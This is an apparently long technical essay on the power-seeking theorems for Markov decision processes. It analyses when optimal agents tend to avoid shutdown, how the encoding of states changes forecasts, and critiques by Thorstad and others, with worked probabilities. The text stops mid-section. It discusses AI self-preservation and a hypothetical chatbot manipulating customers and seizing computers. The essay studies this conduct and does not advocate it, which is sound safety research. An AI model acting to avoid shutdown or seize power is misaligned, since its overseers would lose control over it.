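# From theorems about optimal policies to probabilities of what an agent will do

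## What the theorems say and what an observer wants to know

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent behaves when it pursues its goal in the best possible way. Alexander Turner, who began the work as a graduate student at Oregon State University, proved most of them with co-authors. Informally, the best-known result is that for most goals an agent could have, the best course of action avoids shutdown and keeps options open.

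The theorems make precise an older argument known as instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro put forward a version in 2008, and Bostrom (2012) gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argues that attaining any of several things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

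Bostrom offered the thesis as a way to predict what an agent will do. If an agent's designers are competent, one can predict that it will pursue the goal they gave it. If the agent is a copy of a human mind, it may have inherited that person's motives. Instrumental reasons are useful to an observer who has neither kind of information and knows the environment but not the agent's goal. Such an observer wants the probability that a particular agent will end up in a particular state. The theorems supply something close to this but different, and deriving the probability from it takes several steps, each with its own assumptions.

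### States, goals and optimal policies

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

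*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its results with an eight-state environment. From the start state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never return. Each room has an entrance that leads to an upper and a lower state. The rooms differ only in that the agent can stay in either the upper or the lower state of the right room, but only in the lower state of the left room.

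| State | Where the agent can be one step later |
|---|---|
| Start | Shutdown, left entrance or right entrance |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |
| Left entrance | Left upper or left lower |
| Left upper | Left lower |
| Left lower | Left lower or left upper |
| Right entrance | Right upper or right lower |
| Right upper | Right upper or right lower |
| Right lower | Right lower or right upper |

Every move here succeeds with certainty, though the theorems also cover environments with chance in them.

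A policy is a rule that fixes one action for each state. This environment allows 96 policies, but many of them differ only in what the agent would do in states it never reaches. From the start state, the agent can follow eleven different courses: one that shuts down, four that go left and six that go right.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. Whether an agent trained on a reward signal adopts that signal as its goal is a separate question. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. An agent is farsighted when γ is near 1 and gives little weight to anything beyond the next state when γ is near 0.

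To compare policies one needs to know how often each of them brings the agent to each state. The visit distribution of a policy gives this as a discounted number of visits:

f(s) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in state s at step t)

With γ = 0.9, the policy of going right and staying in the upper state makes 1 discounted visit to the start, 0.9 to the right entrance and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 to the upper state. The total is 10, as it is for every policy, because discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ). The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward, and an optimal policy is one with the highest possible value.

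Suppose the agent's goal gives reward 1 to the right upper state, 0.95 to shutdown, 0.9 to the left lower state and 0 to every other state. At γ = 0.9, going right and staying in the upper state is worth 8.1, going left is worth at most 7.29, and shutting down is worth 9 × 0.95 = 8.55, so the agent shuts down. At γ = 0.99, the values are about 98.0 for right, 88.2 for left and 94.1 for shutdown, so the agent goes right. The switch happens at γ = 0.95. Shutdown gives slightly less reward per step but starts giving it one step earlier, because the agent has to pass through an entrance with no reward to reach the right upper state.

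### What Turner and colleagues prove

Turner and colleagues prove that, for every discount rate, going right rather than left is optimal for most reward functions. This is because the agent can do everything in the right room that it can do in the left, though with different states, and it can also stay in the upper state.

The result about shutdown is narrower and concerns only agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. For such an agent, only the long-run state distribution matters, which is the share of its time that it spends in each state in the limit. From the start, the agent can bring about six of these distributions. It can stay in shutdown, in the left lower state, in the right upper state or in the right lower state, or it can alternate forever between the two inner states of either room. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions,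 a policy that maximises average reward ends up in one of the five distributions other than shutdown.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the theorems, Thorstad (2026) restates the shutdown result for this same environment as holding at any discount rate. The proof does not establish this. The argument that works at every discount rate requires one of the rooms to contain an exact copy of the shutdown course. None does, because every course through a room spends a step at an entrance where the agent cannot stay. That step can matter, as the example of the agent with the 0.95 reward for shutdown shows.

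"Most" refers to a count over the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, with each way counted once. The claim is that at least as many of them favour the one option as favour the other, which is much weaker than "nearly all". *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues with a proof that the optimal policy "almost surely" avoids shutdown, which would mean that the exceptions have probability zero. The eight-state environment refutes this. If eight different rewards are assigned at random, the highest falls on shutdown one time in eight, and shutting down at once is then optimal whatever the discount rate. In a larger environment the share is smaller but still above zero.

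The "power" in the paper's title refers to POWER, which is defined for each state as the normalised average, over reward functions, of the best value attainable from it. Turner and colleagues prove results about both POWER and optimal action. An observer who wants to predict behaviour should rely on the results about optimal action, because the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. Upgrading the teleporter to reach the last place would increase this person's power, but for most destinations the upgrade is a waste of time. The paper gives a numerical example in which a farsighted agent with randomly drawn rewards chooses between a state of POWER 3/4 and a state of POWER 2/3. Moving to the more powerful state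 is optimal with probability 1/3, and moving to the less powerful one with probability 2/3.

### Optimal for the goal, and done by the agent

To get from "most reward functions" to a probability, Turner and colleagues represent someone's beliefs about the agent's goal as a probability distribution over reward functions. The optimality probability of an action is the probability, under that distribution, that at least one optimal policy takes it. They can then ask a question very close to the observer's: given beliefs about the goal, knowledge of the environment and the assumption that the agent acts optimally, how probable is it that avoiding shutdown is optimal?

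The probability an observer should give to left being optimal depends on what the observer believes the agent values. At γ = 0.5, it should be 1 for an observer certain that the agent values only the left entrance and 0 for one certain that it values only the right entrance, though both know the environment equally well.

Even after the observer has chosen a distribution and computed the optimality probability of avoiding shutdown, the result is not the probability that the agent will avoid shutdown. One reason is that several actions can be optimal at once. If the agent values all eight states equally, shutting down, going left and going right are all optimal, so each has an optimality probability of 1 and the three add up to 3. The probabilities of what the agent will do must add up to 1, and the definition of optimality probability doesn't specify how an indifferent agent chooses.

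Leave ties aside and the relation is a simple one. Write p for the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal, a for the probability that the agent avoids shutdown when that is optimal, and b for the probability that it avoids shutdown when shutting down is optimal. Then

P(agent avoids shutdown) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The theorems apply only to p. For a perfect planner in an environment without chance, a is 1 and b is 0, so the answer is p. As an illustration, if p = 0.9, a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the answer is 0.68. Bad planning lowers a, and so does chance, because even the best available move in a risky environment may end in shutdown.

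The states an agent ends up in can also differ from those it passes through. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that could stand idle in the middle of a room for ever. Their result implies that a robot maximising average reward will tend not to stay on that spot, but it may well cross it. This distinction matters for most states an observer might ask about, but not for shutdown, because an agent that enters shutdown never leaves.

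### The inference inside Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom's original thesis has the same gap. Thorstad points out that it joins two claims with the word "implying". The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

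Gallow makes much the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*, but for a different reason. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to him than the time it would take, and he might fail.

The theorems deal with Gallow's objection better than with Thorstad's. An optimal policy already takes account of every drawback and risk in the model. If getting rich took more effort than it was worth, it would not be optimal and would not count in favour of the thesis. Turner and colleagues therefore go beyond Goal Realization, which concerns only what it would be good to have, by proving results about what it would be best to do. They still do not establish Goal Pursuit. A reward function could also represent Thorstad's scruples about robbery, by giving low reward to every state in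 which he has robbed someone. Counting reward functions in a way that treats all assignments of the rewards alike does not show how likely real agents are to have one of that sort. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

The predictive value of calling an act convergent also depends on how strong a tendency the term requires. Gallow is willing to call an act convergent if a randomly chosen goal favours it with a probability above 1/n, where n is the number of available acts. The eight-state environment starts with three available moves, so the threshold there is one third. Going right could exceed that threshold and be better than going left for most goals, yet a forecast that the agent will go right could still be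 wrong more often than not.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis but also has doubts about its usefulness. He works with decision trees instead of MDPs, partly because the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may have "limited predictive utility", because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing something about its final goals. He expects better predictions where an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom himself had warned that one can foresee that a superintelligent agent will pursue the convergent values, but not the specific actions it will take to do so.

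Turner and colleagues write in their conclusion that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They also caution that in many real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli go further in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), saying that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. This is why they look for tendencies in other kinds of decision-making.

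An observer who wants a probability that a particular agent will reach a particular state therefore has to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Describe the environment, which includes deciding what counts as a state and whether, for example, shutdown is one state or many.
2. Choose a probability distribution over the agent's possible goals.
3. Compute from it the probability that each course of action is optimal or, if no single distribution is defensible, find bounds that hold for a whole class of them.
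4. Turn these into probabilities of visiting states, with some rule for ties and an allowance for chance.
5. Correct for the ways in which the agent falls short of optimal planning.
6. Replace goals drawn at random with goals that the agent's training could have produced.
7. Compare the prediction with what agents do, and revise it.

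## Describing the environment: which states and actions to count

To predict where an agent will end up, an observer first needs a list of the states it could be in. Choosing a different list can change the prediction from 25% to 97%, even if nothing in the world changes.

### One shutdown state or ninety-seven

Suppose an agent can move from its starting state to shutdown or any of three other states, and then stays forever in the state it enters. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal models each state's reward as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A farsighted agent goes to whichever of the four has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be that state, so the agent ends in shutdown with probability 1/4.

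Now suppose the observer describes shutdown in more detail, listing 97 ways of being off that differ in the contents of the machine's memory or the lights on its front panel. The agent can choose among them, and each has its own independent reward. There are now 100 states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability of shutdown is 97/100. If the observer keeps the 97 states but draws a single reward for all of them, there are only four independent draws and the probability is 1/4 again. If the observer counts shutdown as one state and combines the three other states into one, the probability is 1/2.

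Each extra way of being off makes it more likely that the best state is a shutdown state, because the rewards of different states are assumed to be independent. Under this assumption, knowing how much the agent values being off with a green light doesn't help the observer predict how much it values being off with a red one. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists independent, identically distributed rewards among the assumptions of the early results.

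The later theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't assume independence. It counts the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, but this count depends on the list of states in the same way. Suppose a reward function gives one reward to all 97 shutdown states and three different rewards to the other three states. There are 970,200 distinct ways to reassign these rewards over the hundred states, and only six of them still treat the 97 alike. The rest reward some shutdown states differently from others, so they describe agents that care about the lights on the panel.

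Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goal in a similar way. He assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as probable as any permutation of it, but deliberately does not assume independence. Under this assumption, an agent that breaks ties at random would still choose shutdown with probability 1/4 from the short list and 97/100 from the long one, so treating all outcomes alike is neutral only relative to a given list of outcomes.

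It also matters whether the agent can choose among the 97. If it can, the finer description raises the forecast of shutdown to 0.97. If chance decides how the machine stops, the value of shutting down is the average of 97 independent rewards, which is nearly always close to 1/2. The agent then shuts down only when the other three rewards all fall below that average, which happens with probability of about 0.13, half the forecast from the coarser description.

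One of Tarsney's arguments for survival does not depend on counting states. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so it has only one possible lottery, or probability distribution over outcomes. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival offers everything that destruction offers and usually more, so no goal makes survival the worse choice. The argument still holds with a finer list of outcomes, as long as idleness and destruction lead to the same ones. Tarsney admits that this condition is somewhat idealised. The argument fails if the list records whether the machine is running, because an agent could then value being off for its own sake.

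### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this dependence on states to object to the theorems. His Dreamland Problem takes the eight-state environment with the two rooms and replaces its shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can get from any state in the network to any other in one step, and each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room, and the theorem that favoured right over left now favours Dreamland over both, at every discount rate.

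Three dream states are enough for this, provided the agent can also stay in each of them. With 97 dream states and independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a farsighted agent settles in Dreamland with probability 0.97. The corresponding figure for the single shutdown state is 0.24.

Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger just by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent treats a huge network of states much as it would treat a single shutdown state, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

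Accepting the result commits a defender to less than Thorstad suggests. The theorem counts goals over the enlarged set of states, but adding Dreamland to an existing agent's world does not give the agent a new goal. Dreamland would attract only agents whose goals distinguish one dream state from another. An agent that cares about a factory's output will probably give every sheep-counting state the same reward, in which case the probability that it enters returns to about 0.24.

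The second answer is better, and it does rule out counting states as such. It leaves room for counting the things that an agent's goals distinguish. In the four-state case the probability of shutdown stays at 1/4 however many ways of being off there are, as long as the agent does not care which of them it is in. But the observer then needs a reason for treating the other three states as different from one another, and the reason has to come from what such agents are likely to want. A diagram of which state leads to which can't supply it. (Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had a permuted version of its goal, which is a question about training.)

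### Does the agent's encoding settle the matter?

A critic raised an early form of this objection to Turner on an online forum for alignment research. The critic suggested that a dead-end state in one of Turner's diagrams might really be a million states that look alike to us, in which case most goals would favour the dead end. What the theorems imply would then depend on the modeller's arbitrary choice of which states to count as distinct.

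Turner once thought so too, but later rejected the idea. When engineers train a policy, they decide what it receives as input, such as a camera image or a game screen, and what its outputs do, such as sending a number to a motor. If what the policy sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, these input and output encodings and the workings of the environment completely determine the MDP. In the video game Pac-Man, whether death by the red ghost is one state or an astronomical number of them is therefore a fact about the software, which an observer may be unsure of but can't choose.

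Another participant objected that this only moved the arbitrariness to the choice of encoding. Pac-Man could be described with just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Running from the ghost would then leave the player with no more options than running into it. Turner answered that the encoding isn't arbitrary, because the architecture people build is also a matter of fact. He said the observer should combine the dynamics of the world with beliefs about which architecture will be built and about the reward function given each architecture.

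This reply is right about the list of states, but the list does not determine the forecast. An encoding fixes only which differences a goal could depend on, so forecasting also requires knowing which of those differences the goal actually depends on.

For example, in Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues assume that the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the game, so there are many different "game over" states. They prove that an agent maximising average reward tends not to die immediately, because staying alive lets it reach thousands of other long-run distributions. Some of these may be later "game over" screens, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that the agent never loses. If losing screens outnumber the ways of staying alive, and rewards are independent across states, the agent will probably lose on purpose eventually.

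The same paper suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options. If the encoding has 999 states for different patterns of shards and one for the intact vase, and the agent can bring about any of them, independent rewards imply that the vase ends up broken with probability 0.999.

Language models make a good test because we know how to encode them as states and actions. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the state is the content of the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in. An action adds one token, a word or part of a word. Once the window is full or the model produces a stop token, the text is finished and the state never changes again.

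A miniature version with room for five tokens and a vocabulary of ten ordinary tokens and a stop token has 111,111 finished texts, of which 100,000 fill the window without a stop. Under independent rewards, a farsighted optimal policy fills the window with probability 0.9 and stops at once with probability 1/111,111. If the vocabulary had tens of thousands of tokens or more, as in a real model, the policy would almost never stop early. Real chatbots usually stop long before they have to. The forecast uses the right states and actions, but it fails mainly because nobody trains a chatbot on rewards that vary at random from one text to the next.

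A known system can also be encoded in two ways. *CPGD* (2025), which proposes a training method for language models, describes two widely used encodings. One treats each token as an action. The other treats the whole response as a single action and the prompt alone as the state, so the episode ends after one step.

For a fixed goal, it can be harmless to count tokens rather than whole utterances as actions. *ArCHer* (2024), on training models to act over many turns of conversation, converts an MDP whose actions are utterances into one whose actions are tokens, so that every policy has an equivalent value in both. The token-level MDP gives reward only at the end of each utterance, whereas independent rewards over states also reward unfinished texts. Suppose a model can either stop at once or write two tokens, each of them A or B. If each of the five possible responses has an independent reward,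 stopping at once is best with probability 1/5. If each partial text also has an independent reward, a very short-sighted agent compares only the three states it can reach next, and stops with probability 1/3.

If nobody has built the system yet, the encoding is also uncertain. Suppose an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to distinguish 97 ways of being off or none, and assumes independent rewards over whatever it distinguishes. The average forecast for the four-state case is then 0.61, which fits neither kind of agent.

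Even a known encoding may fail to yield an MDP. A single camera image doesn't show which way a ball is rolling, so what comes next also depends on earlier images. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* converts environments that depend on a fixed number of past steps into equivalent Markov ones. The usual way to do this is to include the recent past in the state, so that a thousand possible images become a million possible pairs of images. An observer who then gives every pair an independent reward changes the assumed goals as well as the description of the environment.

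### The text-only chatbot

Turner and the first critic then argued at length about a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Its state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. If the chatbot can keep sending messages after the customer closes the window, every message it could send leads to a branch of the same size. Under independent rewards, no branch is then more likely than another to contain the best outcome, so nothing is instrumentally convergent in this environment.

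Turner accepted that. The critic thought it could not be the whole story, since a capable enough chatbot might manipulate the customer, seize control of computers and stop anyone from interfering, all to increase its sales. Turner replied that the critic had one particular goal in mind, whereas the thesis is about most goals. Turner also said the critic was picturing a world outside the text, which the text model leaves out. In that model, nothing that happens to the customer can reduce the chatbot's ability to write.

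Real language models meet part of the critic's description. As *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) points out, the text so far records every token, including any inserted by a software tool, so each state has only one possible history and the states form a tree. But the tendencies disappear only if the branches also match in size. The states of the miniature language model with the stop token form a tree, yet the model has a strong tendency to keep writing because stopping cuts a branch short. A customer who can end the conversation by leaving has a similar effect.

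The critic then extended the argument to any environment by adding a log of the agent's actions that affects nothing else. If the agent always has the same number of actions available, adding the log makes the states form a tree with equal branches, and the tendencies disappear.

For example, an agent first decides whether to shut down and then presses a left or right button three times. While the agent is running, a display shows how many times the agent has pressed the right button. After shutdown, the display shows "off" and the buttons do nothing. The observer gives an independent reward to each possibility on the list, and the agent brings about the one with the highest reward.

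| What the rewards attach to | Possibilities with shutdown | Possibilities without | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final display | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| The whole sequence of displays | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| The whole sequence of actions | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

The tendency to avoid shutdown becomes stronger when the description of the environment records what the agent sees, and disappears when it records what the agent does. Turner later made the same comparison in general terms. In deterministic environments, the tendencies are moderate for rewards on states, strong for goals about histories of observations, and absent for goals about histories of actions, most of which make optimal behaviour look like random twitching.

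The critic took the disappearance as a sign that something had gone wrong, because a log that affects nothing should not determine whether agents avoid shutdown. The log need not be literal, because if the laws of physics are deterministic and can be run backwards, a complete description of the present is enough to work out the past, usually including the agent's actions.

Turner answered that the observer should carry the original goals over to the new description. A goal that concerned only the final display gives the same reward to every sequence of button presses that ends in that display. With such goals, the probability of shutdown is 1/5 with or without a log. It rises to 1/2 only if the observer instead draws a new reward for every combination of display and log. Turner added that the goals people might want to give an agent are structured and don't look like random preferences over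 sequences of actions, so one should still expect instrumental convergence in practice.

They also disagreed about whether the log was special. The critic compared it to security camera footage of the agent's room. Turner pointed out that a dead agent can't affect what the camera records, whereas the imagined log keeps recording choices that have no other effect. In the button case, a log that stops at shutdown leaves one possibility with shutdown and eight without, so the probability of shutdown falls to 1/9. The critic replied that one could replace death with confinement in a box, where the agent's movements still leave traces but change nothing outside.

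The two sides did not agree, though neither could defend giving every state an independent reward as a neutral way to represent ignorance. The critic wanted to give simple goals more weight, so that goals that depend on the log would count for little. Turner was not convinced, since many goals that refer to a log are simple to state. The structure of real goals therefore restores the tendency to avoid shutdown only if it is the right kind of structure, which is a claim about the distribution over goals.

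### Checks for an observer

The safest approach is to work out which differences the agent's goals could plausibly depend on before listing the states. Two states that no plausible goal distinguishes should share a reward, however different their encodings look. For each group of similar states, the observer should ask whether the agent can choose among them or chance decides. The observer should also check whether the agent's actions still change the state after shutdown, because if they do, the model may not capture the difference between being on and being off.

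The next check is to recompute the forecast with finer and coarser lists, and with rewards that are neither identical nor independent. In the four-state case, being off could have a basic reward between 0 and 1, like each of the other three states. Each of the 97 ways of being off would then add its own bonus between 0 and some maximum, with all values equally likely.

| Largest possible bonus | Probability of shutdown |
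|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |

When the largest bonus is 0.1, the probability is 0.30 with one way of being off, 0.35 with 97, and 0.35 with a million. If the agent cares only a little about how it is off, listing many ways has a limited effect on the probability. It is then more useful for the observer to find out how much the agent's goals vary within a group of states than to count the states in it.

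The forecast should include its range across the lists of states and actions that fit what is known about the agent. For the four-state agent, the forecast is 0.25 if the agent does not care how it is off, 0.97 if it cares about every detail of being off and can choose those details, and 0.13 if it cares but chance decides them. If the forecast barely changes across the lists, a single number is enough.

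## Choosing a distribution over goals and computing what is optimal

After fixing the list of states, the observer assigns a probability to each possible goal. Under one common distribution, a farsighted agent in the eight-state environment with the two rooms has a 47% probability of going right, 29% of going left and 24% of shutting down. Under another distribution, which treats the eight states just as evenly, left and right are equally probable.

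### What the probabilities are about

The distribution over reward functions can express an observer's ignorance, which is how Turner and colleagues introduce it. An observer might know the environment but not which extra rewards the designers added to speed up learning. A figure of 24% for shutdown then means the observer should be 24% confident that shutting down is the best move for that particular agent.

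The distribution could instead describe how common different goals are among the agents that people build. The figure of 24% would then be a prediction about a population, which someone could check by counting the agents that shut down. If the goals of a thousand agents vary independently with these frequencies, about 240 of the agents will shut down. If all thousand are copies of one agent whose goal the observer doesn't know, either all of them will shut down or none will, and 24% is the probability that all of them will.

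Evidence about frequencies must come from the agents themselves. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some permutations of a reward function than others.

A distribution can also represent how often a training process would produce each goal if someone repeated it with different random starting points. This supports predictions about reruns and about how easily a given agent could have turned out differently. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to understand the theorems. On this reading, an agent that prefers shutdown does so by luck, because it could easily have had a permuted version of its values.

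Thorstad doubts that this is true of agents with some capacity to learn values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a different upbringing could easily have swapped the two values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 makes the counting argument look stronger without making the crimes any more likely. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value, but nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

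The example is a good argument against treating permutations as equally likely results of training or as frequencies. It doesn't refute a distribution that only expresses ignorance. But if an observer knows that someone trained the agent, and roughly for what purpose, the distribution should reflect that knowledge.

These probabilities also describe an observer's uncertainty about the agent's reward function, which the agent itself knows. Thorstad presents them as the agent's own credences about its rewards, but an agent with those credences would behave differently, because it would maximise the average over the possible reward functions. If it thought every state's reward was an independent draw between 0 and 1, each state would have the same expected reward of 1/2, and it would be indifferent between all its options.

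### From a distribution to a probability

Turner and colleagues define optimality probability not only for single actions but also for any set F of visit distributions, and hence for any set of courses through the environment:

P(F, γ) = probability that at least one course in F is optimal at discount rate γ

An observer can therefore ask about combinations of courses that don't correspond to any single action. One of the paper's examples is a set of two courses. The first is to shut down, and the second is to go right and stay in the upper state.

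Many courses can be left out of the calculation because they are dominated, meaning that no reward function at any discount rate makes them the only best course. One dominated course is to enter the left room by the upper state, move to the lower one and stay there. If the upper state is worth more than the lower, the agent should keep returning to it, and if it is worth less, the agent should have gone straight to the lower state.

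Of the eleven courses in the eight-state environment, this leaves five:

- shut down
- go left and stay in the lower state
- go left, enter the upper state and alternate between the two
- go right and stay in the upper state
- go right and stay in the lower state

The same thing happens with the six long-run state distributions. Alternating forever between two states in the right room gives the agent the average of their rewards, but it could get the larger reward at every step by staying in the better state.

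If rewards come from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that dominated courses then have an optimality probability of zero at every discount rate, and that the probability for a set of courses is the sum of its members' probabilities. He also proves that these probabilities change continuously with the discount rate. The additive results do not carry over to distributions that allow ties, such as those in which every reward is 0 or 1.

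### The eight-state example with uniform rewards

Let each state's reward be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At a discount rate γ of exactly 0, only the reward at the start would count, and every policy would be optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore use the limit as γ approaches 0. In this limit, the agent goes to whichever of the three next states has the highest reward, so right, left and shutdown each have probability 1/3 of being optimal. Turner proves more generally that if rewards are independent and identically distributed and the environment is deterministic, moves to different states are equally likely to be optimal in this limit. The number of options available after each move doesn't affect these probabilities, because the agent looks only one step ahead.

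As γ approaches 1, the rewards at the start and at the two entrances stop mattering, because the agent passes through those states only once. Five rewards remain, and we can consider the five undominated courses one at a time.

Staying in the left lower state is best when that state has the highest of the five rewards, which happens with probability 1/5.

Alternating in the left room is best when the upper state has a higher reward than the lower one and the average m of these two rewards exceeds each of the other three rewards. The first condition has probability 1/2. For a given m, three independent uniform rewards all fall below m with probability m³, and the expected value of m³ is 3/16 when m is the average of two uniform draws. The two conditions are independent because which draw is larger doesn't affect their average, so the probability that both hold is 1/2 × 3/16 = 3/32.

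What is left is 1 − 1/5 − 3/32 = 113/160. It divides equally among shutdown, the right upper state and the right lower state, because the agent can stay in any of the three and gains nothing by alternating. Each has probability 113/480. Therefore:

- right: 2 × 113/480 = 113/240, or 47.1%
- left: 1/5 + 3/32 = 47/160, or 29.4%
- shutdown: 113/480, or 23.5%

Turner and colleagues use the example of shutting down or staying in the right upper state, and the probability that one or the other is optimal is also 113/240.

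At discount rates in between, the entrances' rewards also matter. At γ = 0.5, the optimal course is the one with the largest of three numbers. Shutdown's number is its reward. The right room's is half the entrance's reward plus half the larger of the two inner rewards. The left room's is half the entrance's reward plus half the larger of two quantities, the lower state's reward and a weighted average that gives the upper state's reward a weight of two-thirds and the lower state's one-third. Integrating over the seven rewards gives the middle row of this table.

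| Discount rate | Right | Left | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.0% | 30.6% | 32.4% |
| Approaching 1 | 47.1% | 29.4% | 23.5% |

At γ = 0.5, shutting down is more likely to be optimal than going left. A room's value averages the reward of its entrance with other rewards, and such an average is rarely very high, whereas the value of shutting down depends only on the reward for shutdown. This result contradicts Thorstad's version of the theorem, which puts left ahead of shutdown for most distributions at every discount rate. Relabelling the states leaves independent uniform rewards unchanged, so this distribution is the only member of its orbit (the set of all its permuted versions). A claim about most members of every orbit must therefore hold for this distribution, and at γ = 0.5 it doesn't. Thorstad limits the claim to distributions over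 finitely many reward functions, but shutdown is still more likely to be optimal than left if a fine grid of rewards replaces the continuous range.

Even for γ near 1, going right has less than a 50% chance of being optimal, and Turner gives an example in which even the action most likely to be optimal has only a 40% chance. A forecast should therefore give the probability of each move, not just the most likely one.

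### Sampling in larger environments

The exact calculation was short because the longest useful cycle had two states. In a larger environment, an agent may do best by going round a loop of four or five states, and the value of a loop is the average of all its rewards. Turner shows that comparing two sets of long-run distributions can require working out, for example, whether the best of two four-state loops and one five-state loop is more likely than not to beat the best of one four-state loop and two five-state loops. Such questions often have no simple answer, and the result can depend on the shape of the reward distribution. He concludes that we can't use a simple rule about the graph to determine which set is more likely to contain the optimum.

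The practical alternative is to sample:

1. Draw a reward function from the chosen distribution.
2. Solve the environment for it with a standard method such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state until the estimates settle.
3. Record every action at the starting state that reaches the highest value, allowing for rounding error, and note when there is more than one.
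4. Repeat, and divide each count by the number of draws.

With 10,000 draws, the sampling error in the eight-state example is at most about one percentage point either way (at 95% confidence). Estimating the probability of rare outcomes takes more draws, because even if shutdown is never optimal in 10,000 draws, the probability that it is optimal could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Using the same draws for several discount rates makes comparisons between the rates more precise.

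Turner and colleagues link to code that computes optimality probabilities for small deterministic environments under uniform rewards. The sampling method also handles stochastic environments and any distribution that a program can sample from. Its main limit is that it requires solving the environment once for each sampled reward function, and in a realistic environment even one solution may be impossible to compute.

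Extra draws reduce only the sampling error. They do nothing about a badly chosen distribution, and that error can be much larger.

### Equally symmetric distributions with different answers

Now suppose that one of the eight states, chosen uniformly at random, has a reward of 1 and the other seven have a reward of 0. Like independent uniform rewards, this distribution is symmetric between states, since relabelling them leaves it unchanged.

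If the reward is in the left entrance, left upper or left lower state, going left is the only optimal move. If it is in one of the three states on the right, going right is. If it is in shutdown, the agent shuts down. If it is at the start, the agent has already collected all it can get, and all three moves tie. Left and right are each uniquely optimal in 3 cases of 8, and shutdown in 1. (The optimality probabilities, which count ties in full, are 4/8, 4/8 and 2/8.)

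The tendency to go right has disappeared. The right room also lets the agent stay in its upper state. An agent that values only the left upper state can't stay there, so it visits that state every other step. This is worth less than staying would be, but more than anything the agent could get elsewhere, so it still goes left. These results hold at every discount rate between 0 and 1. Turner proves that in a deterministic environment, a goal that rewards a single state has a policy that is optimal at all discount rates, which is to take the shortest path to that state.

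The theorem about left and right still holds, because it guarantees only that at least as many permutations favour right as favour left, and here the numbers are equal. The tendency returns when two states are rewarded instead of one. For a farsighted agent, right is uniquely optimal for 10 of the 28 possible pairs, left for 8 and shutdown for 7, while left and right tie for the remaining 3.

The same effect occurs without ties. If rewards are continuous but spread over so many orders of magnitude that the largest is nearly always more than twice the second largest, half of the largest reward still exceeds any other reward. Alternating in the left room then becomes as likely to be optimal as staying in any one state, and the probabilities of left and right both approach 40%.

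The following table compares several distributions as γ approaches 1. Each distribution treats the states alike. The normal distribution is the bell curve. The exponential distribution makes low rewards common and higher ones progressively rarer.

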